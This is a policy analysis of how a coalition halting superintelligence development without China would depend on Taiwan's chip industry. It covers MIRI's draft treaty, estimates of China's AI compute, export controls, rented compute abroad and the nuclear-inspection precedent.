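# Taiwan's chip industry and a superintelligence halt that China does not join

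## What a halt without China would require, and where Taiwan comes in

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, and some researchers want governments to prevent anyone from building it until someone can show how to do so safely. They propose a halt, an agreed and verified stop to developing more capable general AI. Existing systems would stay in use, as would narrow ones such as the software in a self-driving car. The coalition is the group of countries that have joined the halt. A holdout is a country outside the coalition that could develop frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day.

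Most proposals for a halt assume that China signs. If it doesn't, the other countries have to stop their own work and also keep China, the second-strongest AI power, from continuing alone. Their best way to do that is to control the supply of hardware. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and nearly all of the best ones pass through factories on Taiwan, an island of 23 million people that China claims as its territory.

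### The draft agreement

One of the most detailed designs for a halt comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article, with commentary.

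The United States and China run the arrangement as the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the technical staff's decisions. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a training run large enough to need monitoring also needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

The main rule limits how much computation can be used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23. These limits are low compared with recent models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models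 had passed 10^25 by 2025.

Inspectors can only enforce a limit on training if they know where the chips are. Members would therefore have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored buildings, and track new chips from the factory onwards. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of those chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The cut-off is set at 16 because that many H100s, even at full speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, whereas 10,000 would need 28 hours.

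The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. By the estimate they use, the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, which would put it below the monitoring threshold. So members would have to stop or supervise work on much better training methods and on more efficient AI chips.

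### How much time the American lead buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years.

The six-month estimate dates from 2025, and later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Some observers concluded that China had caught up, as in Axios' *China just erased America's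 AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects was more cautious and guessed three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap had shrunk to weeks, the lowest of these estimates, as reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

A gap of "weeks" is hard to reconcile with the hacking tests that British and American government testers ran on K3, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing attacks on real software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. UK AISI had earlier placed open models, the downloadable kind that Chinese companies mostly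 release, four to seven months behind, and The Decoder judged that the K3 results fit that pattern.

But by late November, American measures were putting pressure on Chinese AI developers. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI is late with its next flagship, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026) forecasts up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

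Four to nine months seems a fair range for China's lag at the end of 2026, and it still includes the six-month figure. The range is less precise than it looks because it compares only released models and misses any that companies hold back. It also measures the gap while both sides are advancing. If the Americans stopped, Chinese labs could keep distilling existing American models until they reached the level where those models had stopped improving. After that they would have nobody to copy and might well slow down. How far superintelligence lies beyond that level is unclear, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A coalition can hope for much more than six months, but it would be rash to plan on it.

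### What a coalition without China has to do

Adding more countries to the halt does not let the coalition wait longer, because China would still be the nearest rival even if Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands all joined. The coalition has to stop its own development, keep China's capability from growing, and stay able to respond if China comes near superintelligence anyway.

The draft's rules on stopping would need the least rewriting. The thresholds and monitored buildings would work much as before, though the Executive Council would shrink to one member unless other countries took China's seat. The coalition also has a selfish reason to be strict about stopping, because a Chinese lab can acquire any advance made inside the coalition by distilling its models, copying its publications or hiring its researchers.

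Keeping China's capability from growing is a different matter, because the draft's rules on outsiders were designed with weaker countries in mind. Under Article I, only members may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members deny everyone else both the chips and the means of making them. Applied to China, that is a full embargo on AI hardware. In a post on countries that stay outside, MIRI argued that such an embargo becomes more effective over time, since chips wear out and go out of date, and pointed to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats states that refuse to cooperate. Neither is an encouraging model for China, because North Korea still built nuclear weapons and both countries matter far less to world trade than China does.

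MIRI also concedes in its post that better algorithms in an outside state could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though only after many years of research by a state with little computing power. China already has a great deal of computing power. If its researchers kept up the threefold yearly gain, a fixed stock of chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years. So a chip embargo can slow China's progress, perhaps by a lot, but cannot by itself keep China's AI capabilities from growing. To do that, the coalition would also have to cut off China's access to rented computing abroad, prevent distillation and the movement of researchers, and hope that Chinese researchers need large experiments to find better methods.

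To respond, a coalition must first notice a superintelligence project in time. The draft then provides for escalating measures, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and ending, as a last resort, with narrow attacks on the facilities concerned. Scher and colleagues also mention, with evident discomfort, that leaders who fear someone else's project might drop the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. A coalition that wants to be able even to threaten this must keep its own chips working and be able to replace them.

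Each of these requirements involves Taiwan to a different degree. The embargo depends on it most, because the other controls would hardly matter if Taiwanese factories sold freely to Chinese buyers. The coalition's policing of itself also depends on Taiwan, because the counting of chips starts there. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a regime that tracks each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its place in a controlled building, and they consider it feasible only because so few companies make the chips. The capacity to respond is tied to Taiwan least directly but most awkwardly. The coalition's replacement chips come from an island within reach of Chinese missiles, so Taiwan is an obvious place for Beijing to retaliate against any pressure on Chinese data centres.

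### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia's engineers, mostly in the United States, design the circuits for an Nvidia processor that trains large models. American companies design the vast majority of AI chips, as MIRI notes, and Nvidia designs most of them. Taiwan's part in design is small. Nvidia owns no fab (a factory that makes chips), so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs.

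The foundry needs machines that can print patterns only nanometres wide. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. Taiwan has many of them, all imported.

Nvidia's foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants by MIRI's account. Turning a blank silicon wafer into processors takes it roughly three months and many hundreds of steps. It makes them on manufacturing generations, or nodes, that the industry calls 4 to 6 nanometres, though these names no longer measure any part of the chip. Nvidia's 2026 processors moved on to 3 nanometres, and the leading-edge node, the newest in volume production, is 2 nanometres. Nearly all of this work happens in Taiwan, though a growing amount happens at TSMC's site in Arizona. The main exception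 to TSMC's dominance is China, where the foundry SMIC makes processors for Huawei.

A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. HBM production mostly bypasses Taiwan, but Micron makes much of its memory there, and SK Hynix buys the bottom layer of each stack in its latest generation of HBM from TSMC.

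The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the parts sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the thousands of connections between them. Taiwan may be hardest to replace at this step. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield (the fraction of units that work). TSMC does nearly all of this packaging in Taiwan and passes some of the overflow to other Taiwanese firms, such as ASE. A country that built its own fab for AI processors might still have to ship them to Taiwan for packaging.

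The last step is mounting the finished chips in servers with power supplies, cooling and network links. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron make about 90 percent of AI servers, by the usual industry estimate. But many of the assembly lines they own are in Mexico, the United States and other countries, and this step is the easiest of all to move.

### "90 percent of advanced chips"

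In 2022, Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity for making logic chips (the kind that compute, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 31 percent, according to the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan, or TSMC, makes 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. That claim goes back to a 2021 report in which the same two organisations used 2019 data and put 92 percent of this capacity in Taiwan and the rest in South Korea.

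Whichever year one picks, the figure measures factory capacity by location, but a coalition needs to know who makes the AI processors. Outside China, TSMC makes almost all of them and packages nearly all of them too. The figure also combines AI processors with phone and laptop chips, some of which Samsung and Intel make as well, so it understates how much the AI supply depends on TSMC and overstates how much the supply of other chips does. TSMC's share of total foundry revenue, about 70 percent in 2025, is broader still, since it includes older types of chips for cars and production at TSMC's plants outside Taiwan.

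### Taiwan's political status

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that control over bottlenecks like these can give a state power that does not come directly from military superiority. Taiwan has that kind of power, but it also has a much stronger neighbour that denies it is a state. The government of the Republic of China fled to the island in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists, and has governed it ever since. Taiwan has its own army, currency and passports, and has elected its presidents directly since 1996. The People's Republic has never ruled it, but regards it as a province and reserves the right to take it by force. Beijing has held China's seat at the United Nations since 1971, and only about a dozen states now recognise Taipei. The United States switched its recognition to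 Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, sells the island weapons under a law passed that year, and leaves open whether it would fight to defend it. MIRI's post lists Taiwan among the "countries" whose participation a halt would need. If Washington called Taiwan a country in a treaty, it would overturn more than four decades of its own policy and give Beijing a reason unrelated to AI to object to the halt.

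## Estimating how much of China's computing power depends on Taiwan

A coalition that wants to hold China back through chips needs to know how many AI chips China already has (the stock) and how many it adds each year (the inflow). Cutting China off from Taiwan shrinks the inflow but leaves the stock untouched. Nobody outside China knows either number, and Beijing may not know them precisely either, because smuggled chips go unreported. The public estimates come from adding up the computing power that Chinese companies get from each source.

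### The stock at the end of 2025

The most complete count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026. Zakaria estimated China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about a million of these in foreign data centres, and the other 1.8 million are in China.

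The most reliable part of the count is the 460,000 H100-equivalents (range 395,000 to 570,000) that Chinese companies bought legally from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, because both sellers publish accounts. When Washington tightened its export rules, Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with them. Chinese buyers bought nearly 1.5 million of one of these chips, the H20, but they amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 has plenty of memory, so it may be better than an H100 at running finished models. H100-equivalents understate its value for that purpose but give a fair idea of its value for training, which a halt would limit.

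Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Zakaria estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its estimate is higher mainly because Epoch thinks smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to lawful buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to include undetected cases, using a guess that between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling has come to light. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. Zakaria's estimate is uncertain too. Its median for 2025 alone rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after American prosecutors charged people at one server maker, Supermicro.

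The last part of the stock is Chinese-designed chips, equivalent to 904,000 H100s (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei's Ascend chips make up about 700,000 of that. These also depend partly on Taiwan, because Huawei got around export controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. The Ascend 910B uses one and the newer 910C uses two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in Zakaria's count needed 1.9 million dies. SMIC made some of these dies, but the TSMC stockpile could have supplied them all.

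If Epoch's figure for smuggling is right, the stock inside China at the end of 2025 was about 2 million H100-equivalents. TSMC made the legally sold and smuggled chips, which account for 55 percent of the total. If it also made most of Huawei's dies, its share rises towards 90 percent. Most of China's present computing power therefore came from Taiwan through past sales and leaks, and a coalition can't recall any of it.

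ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by Nick Corvino, started from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. This is only a rough check on the total, because the result depends on Corvino's assumption that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. He gave a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. At 10 percent the estimate would be roughly 5.6 million, and at 30 percent about 1.9 million.

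The other check is a Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. It put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the kind that Chinese statistics normally count, so the official figure would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents, reasonably close to Zakaria's 1.8 million. If the officials counted operations on less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the figure would be 800,000.

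### What China added in 2026

China's legal purchases of foreign chips have nearly stopped. Washington offered licences for Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100, but limited exports to half the computing power that the seller shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that by March uncertainty over the rules had stalled sales, and that Nvidia switched the factory time it had booked at TSMC to newer chips for American buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share in China had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but it and ByteDance now expect to put Chinese chips first, according to The News International's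 *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026).

There is no published estimate of chip smuggling into China for 2026. Epoch AI put the flow at 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025 (range 189,000 to 1.3 million). American authorities have since broken up several large operations, which should reduce the flow, but each smuggled chip is now more powerful. The 2025 figure can serve as a placeholder for 2026.

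Huawei is now the largest source. In a separate study of the company, Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips equal only 880,000 H100s, because even Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the arithmetic power of an H100. About 430,000 of them are older 910Cs, equivalent to about 330,000 H100s. Huawei can build 910Cs only while its stockpiled foreign parts last, and many of their dies probably came from TSMC. The other 2026 chips, equivalent to about 550,000 H100s, mostly use dies from SMIC.

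Other Chinese designers also add computing power. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, one of the larger ones, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. If these perform like its past chips and Cambricon can get enough of SMIC's production, they would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

The table puts these estimates together, in H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Held at the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | If Taiwan's output is denied to China |
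|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Close to zero | Ends |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 480,000 if the 2025 rate continued (189,000–1.3 million) | Ends only if the coalition also tracks chips sold to other countries |
| Huawei chips with TSMC dies | Up to 700,000 | Up to 330,000 | Ends, though the stockpile is nearly gone anyway |
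| Huawei chips with SMIC dies | The rest of Huawei's 700,000 | About 550,000 | Continues |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 200,000 | 130,000 for Cambricon alone | Continues at SMIC, ends at TSMC |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Unknown | Growth ends, existing rentals continue |

On these figures, China adds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and ends the year with about 3.5 million on its own soil, though the total could easily be off by more than a million in either direction. About half of the computing power added in 2026 depends on Taiwan, a much smaller share than for the total. The share for new additions will probably fall further, because the stockpile of TSMC dies is running out while SMIC's output grows. A coalition formed in 2028 would therefore achieve less by cutting China off from Taiwan than one formed today.

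### Limits that Taiwan does not control

China's own chip production is limited mostly by a shortage of memory. Before American export controls tightened in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and its product is two generations behind the best. Chinese HBM is enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Huawei has resorted to slower, more ordinary memory for half of this year's chips, which suits only some of the work of running a model.

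Epoch estimates that Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents a year in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. But on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

The other limit is lithography. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times on older equipment. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Its best process packs about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's 2026 chips, and Epoch doubts that SMIC can get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. China's own EUV machines probably won't be ready before 2030.

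SMIC can still make a lot of chips this way. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of Ascend dies. If these figures are right, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now, and a leak of HBM would raise Chinese output faster than a leak of lithography equipment.

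Taiwan controls neither limit. South Korean and American companies make the HBM that China lacks, and the Netherlands decides where ASML's EUV machines go. Even if a coalition closed every route from Taiwan, Huawei's output could still jump if it obtained Korean memory. In an extreme case that Epoch tested, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents.

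Epoch plays down that figure because it would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's production that year. That comparison is fair for a race between Huawei and Nvidia but wrong for a halt. Once the coalition has stopped training larger models, whether China has enough chips to continue alone matters much more than how many Nvidia makes. Even a million H100-equivalents a year, the figure without smuggling, is a lot by that standard.

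### The foundry route, closed from both sides

Until November 2026, some Chinese companies could still openly have AI chips made in Taiwan. The American rules covered chips above certain performance levels, and TSMC could check a customer's design and accept it if it fell below them. Some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in this way until 19 November, according to a source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The number of chips they got is unknown.

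A new American rule then ended this means of approval for Chinese customers. TSMC has told staff to halt the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order chips on the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, so long as they don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC will also look into owners, shipping routes and packaging companies, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries. All of these restrictions follow from American law, and Taiwan's own export law is a separate barrier.

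In July, Shilov (2026) reported in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* that China's own commerce ministry was considering a possible ban on Chinese companies' use of foreign chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* lists Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that would lose access to TSMC and other overseas foundries. According to the article, the proposal is a sign that China already assumes it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan.

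It isn't clear what became of the idea. Draft export controls that China published in October cover chip design, among other technologies (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). Sending a design to a foreign foundry might well count as exporting it. The idea makes little difference to the estimate now, because TSMC has stopped taking the orders anyway. It matters more for bargaining, because a coalition can't get much in return for access that Beijing was considering forbidding.

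### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Taiwanese-made chips without importing them, by renting remote access to servers in countries such as Malaysia or Japan. Tencent, for example, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By Epoch's conversion, that is about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Carnegie adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

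Rented capacity is the least certain part of the count. Zakaria's median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It is based on scattered reports about individual data centres, plus an allowance for those that nobody has found. The four big American cloud companies declined to tell Zakaria what share of their computing goes to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much higher ceiling, estimating that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. China surely isn't renting all of that, but it could be renting more than a million.

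The practice was legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that in 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, decided that renting out computing power was not an export. The rule of 19 November 2026 changes this. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. BIS uses the term "super intelligence" chips for ordinary AI chips.

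Under a US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also applies when a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States also now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it suspects that chips are being diverted.

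The rule has already had some effect. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

The rule's threshold is too high for a halt, though. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group of them. The draft treaty's cut-off for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s, so to match it a coalition would have to set its own limit nearly fifty times lower than the current American one.

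Unlike the rest of China's supply, rented chips are located abroad, so the governments that host them can cut off Chinese users in a day without help from Taiwan. Denying China new Taiwanese chips would only stop this rented capacity from growing. If the host governments stayed out of the coalition, China's long-term rental contracts would continue.

### How fast China's stock could train a model

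Suppose a Chinese lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents and keeps them 40 percent busy, a reasonable figure for large training runs. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, takes them about 7 hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, takes about 290 days.

The same sum works for other numbers of chips:

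| H100-equivalents in use | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 760 (the American rental threshold) | 38 days | 105 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 350,000 (a tenth of China's estimated stock) | 2 hours | 83 days |
| 3.5 million (all of it) | 12 minutes | 8 days |

The bottom row is unrealistic because China's chips are spread over many owners, cities and incompatible designs, and most of them are busy serving customers. A national project that was the government's top priority could more plausibly use a tenth of the stock. Even that may be generous, since Huawei's chips do worse in practice than on paper. In the count above, a 910C equals 77 percent of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it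 could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. However, a lab that trained in 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the times in the table.

Even with these corrections, a chip embargo could not keep China below 10^24 FLOP. If the stock were ten times smaller than estimated, a tenth of that smaller stock would still reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. The size of the stock matters only for much larger runs, which take longer.

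Suppose the coalition keeps China from getting any more chips from any source, while Chinese researchers keep up the threefold yearly gain from better methods that Scher and colleagues assume. After three years, the same chips would do 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much useful work. The 290-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 11 days. China's 3.5 million H100-equivalents would match about 95 million running 2026 methods, nearly five times the total sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

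The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate of progress. Twofold yearly progress gives an 8-fold gain over three years, and fivefold gives a 125-fold gain. The threefold rate comes from a period when researchers had more chips for experiments every year. With a fixed stock, they might well find improvements more slowly. AI systems that do AI research could instead raise the rate, and Scher and colleagues warn of a feedback loop that produces far more capable AI within months or a few years. In that case, the embargo would have little time to work.

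Denying China Taiwan's chips still makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If Chinese companies could buy freely from Taiwan and their stock grew at that pace for three years, it would grow 27-fold. Better methods, at threefold progress a year, would contribute another factor of 27, so China's effective computing power would rise about 730-fold. If China had only its own factories, adding a million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would not quite double and the combined gain would be about 50-fold. Chinese researchers would need almost two and a half years to make up that difference, a factor of about 14, through better methods alone.

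The 730-fold case would be more plausible during a halt than it is now, while chips are scarce. CNAS reported in May that TSMC had sold its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and that new factories take two to four years to build. Every chip for China is now one fewer for an American company. A halt would remove much of the American demand for new AI chips, leaving the factories with room for Chinese orders. The embargo would then matter more than it does today, and keeping it would cost Taiwan more.

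### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Electricity use is a good way to check whether an estimate has missed chips. An H100 with its share of cooling and networking draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring among the ways to find hidden chips, and satellite images of substations and cooling equipment would help. Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them would look more capable than it was.

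Trade records can reveal smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Counting chips at the buyer's sites can also reveal smuggling. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

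Teardowns of chips found in China can also show where their parts were made. Engineers who took apart a Huawei 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If the stockpile runs out in 2026, Ascend chips built in late 2027 should contain neither. Taiwanese dies in one of them would mean that Huawei had hidden a larger stockpile or found a new way to buy them. This check is slow because an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

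An estimate can also be too high. If China had as many chips as the count suggests, its companies should not be cancelling launches or rationing customers' access because they lack computing power. Tencent already expects its next Hunyuan model to be late, according to Radar Digital. A long run of such delays would suggest that many of the counted chips are broken, idle or hard to use.

The most worrying sign would be a Chinese model too large for the known chips to have trained. Outsiders can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at each step and learned from 40 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP in three months would require around 320,000 H100-equivalents. High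 test scores alone are much weaker evidence, because a lab can get them through better methods or by distilling someone else's model. The calculation requires a published model, or at least an honest description of one, and the export controls that Beijing drafted in October would restrict the overseas release of China's top-ranked models.

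## Bringing Taiwan's factories under the halt

To control the supply of AI chips, a coalition has to impose rules on factories in Taiwan, which most of its members do not recognise as a state. Treaties are normally agreements between states, so a government that signed one with Taipei would come close to recognising it, and Beijing breaks off relations with countries that recognise Taiwan. Taiwan has joined a few economic bodies under other names. It entered the World Trade Organization in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", and China, which had joined three weeks earlier, tolerated the name. MIRI's draft treaty would copy an older workaround from arms control.

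### The nuclear precedent

Taiwan says it will abide by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan do the same for the halt by declaring that it considers itself bound and opening its sites to routine and surprise inspections.

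They describe Taiwan as adhering to the NPT "without having signed it", which makes the precedent look stronger than it is. The Republic of China ratified the treaty in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations. The IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States signed their present three-way agreement in December 1971, six weeks after Taipei lost that seat. Its text is in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1972). After the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress kept the agreement in force through the Taiwan Relations Act. Diplomats were preserving promises that a widely recognised government had already made, but Taiwan has made no such promise about a halt on AI.

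Later deals are closer to what a coalition would need. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules through an exchange of letters between the agency and Taiwan's nuclear regulator, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*. In January 2014 the White House sent Congress a new nuclear cooperation agreement between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. These two offices serve as unofficial embassies, and each acts for "the authorities it represents", a phrase that avoids the word "government". The agreement bars Taiwan from having plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Either side can end it with a year's notice, but the main controls on material already supplied would continue. Similar offices have also handled routine matters such as fruit inspection.

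A coalition could use the same arrangement for chips. The two offices would sign an agreement on the halt's limits, Taipei would declare itself bound by them, and an exchange of letters would give the inspectors access. None of this would require diplomatic recognition. If Taiwan adhered without becoming a party, however, the draft's embargo on outsiders would cover it too, and ASML could not readily sell it another machine. The draft would therefore have to be changed to treat Taiwan as a party for purposes of trade.

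Taiwan's nuclear history also shows that inspections can find signs of a secret weapons programme without ending it. Taiwan's military began such a programme after China tested its first bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The reactor came under an inspection agreement in October 1969, according to the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), years before it started up. Inspectors found irregularities in the 1970s and Washington pressed Taipei to stop, but some of the work resumed. The programme ended only in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

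Inspections raised suspicions about Taiwan's nuclear weapons program, but it took an informant and American pressure to end it. The United States could insist that the program stop because Taiwan depended on it for weapons and reactor fuel. Taiwan still depends on the United States for weapons, and its fabs need American software and equipment, so a coalition led by Washington would have a lot of leverage over Taipei.

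### With China as the target

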